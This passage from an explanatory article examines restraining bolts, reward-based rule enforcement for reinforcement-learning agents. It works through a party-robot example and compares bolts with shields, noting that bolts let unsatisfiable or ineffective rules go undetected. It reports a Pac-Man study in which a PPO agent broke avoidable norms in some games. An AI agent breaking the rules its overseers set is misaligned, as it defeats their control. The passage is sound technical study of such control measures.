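This peaks at about 0.39, when p = 0.1. With the automaton state, the robot can keep the rule every evening. The reward is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the added state.

Once the robot has stopped learning, it doesn't need reward to follow its policy, so the hosts could switch off the bolt's rewards without changing its behaviour. The robot would still need the automaton signal. If the signal froze at "none", the robot would keep delivering drinks, and if it froze at "one", a guest who had received nothing would go without.

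"More reward" is therefore an incomplete description of a bolt, because it leaves out the added state, which is already in the first premise of that argument. For rules that require memory, that state is the part of the bolt the robot needs at the real party.

The signal matters much less for the ban on alcohol for minors. When the robot serves only one drink, the automaton is always in its start state before the choice, so its state carries no information about the guest's age. If the reward for keeping the rule is large enough, the robot learns to serve juice with or without the signal.

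### Demanding the impossible

Suppose the hosts' rule requires the robot to serve a guest who has already gone home. The formula is consistent and its automaton has an accepting state, but the robot cannot reach it. The robot never receives the bolt's reward for satisfying the formula, so every policy has the same return as it would without the bolt, and an optimally trained robot behaves as though there were no rule.

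A penalty can become ineffective in the same way. If every policy leads to exactly one violation and rewards are not discounted, the robot loses the same amount whatever it does, so the penalty doesn't affect its choices.

Conflicting norms are a less extreme case, because the agent can still follow one of them. In Neufeld and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments, the agent violated either the hungry norm or the vegan norm in any game where the score reached 100. The hungry norm ranked higher, so the best response was to eat one ghost in time and no others.

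The PPO agent usually did this, but it ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games. In 1.6% of games it ate a ghost and still broke the hungry norm. The bolt led to a reasonable compromise when the agent could not satisfy both norms, but some avoidable violations still occurred.

The hosts would have found the problem earlier with a shield, because software cannot build one for requirements that no strategy can meet. With a bolt, training runs as usual and produces a policy even when no strategy can meet the requirements. The hosts can run a satisfiability check beforehand, but it finds only formulas that contradict themselves, so it would miss a rule about an absent guest, which is logically consistent.

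The automaton will at least reject every evening, which alerts the hosts that something is wrong. But it would also do so if the robot could follow the rule but had not yet learned to, or if the reward were too small to make following it worthwhile. To tell these cases apart, the hosts need to know what the robot's actions can bring about, and a bolt does not contain that information.
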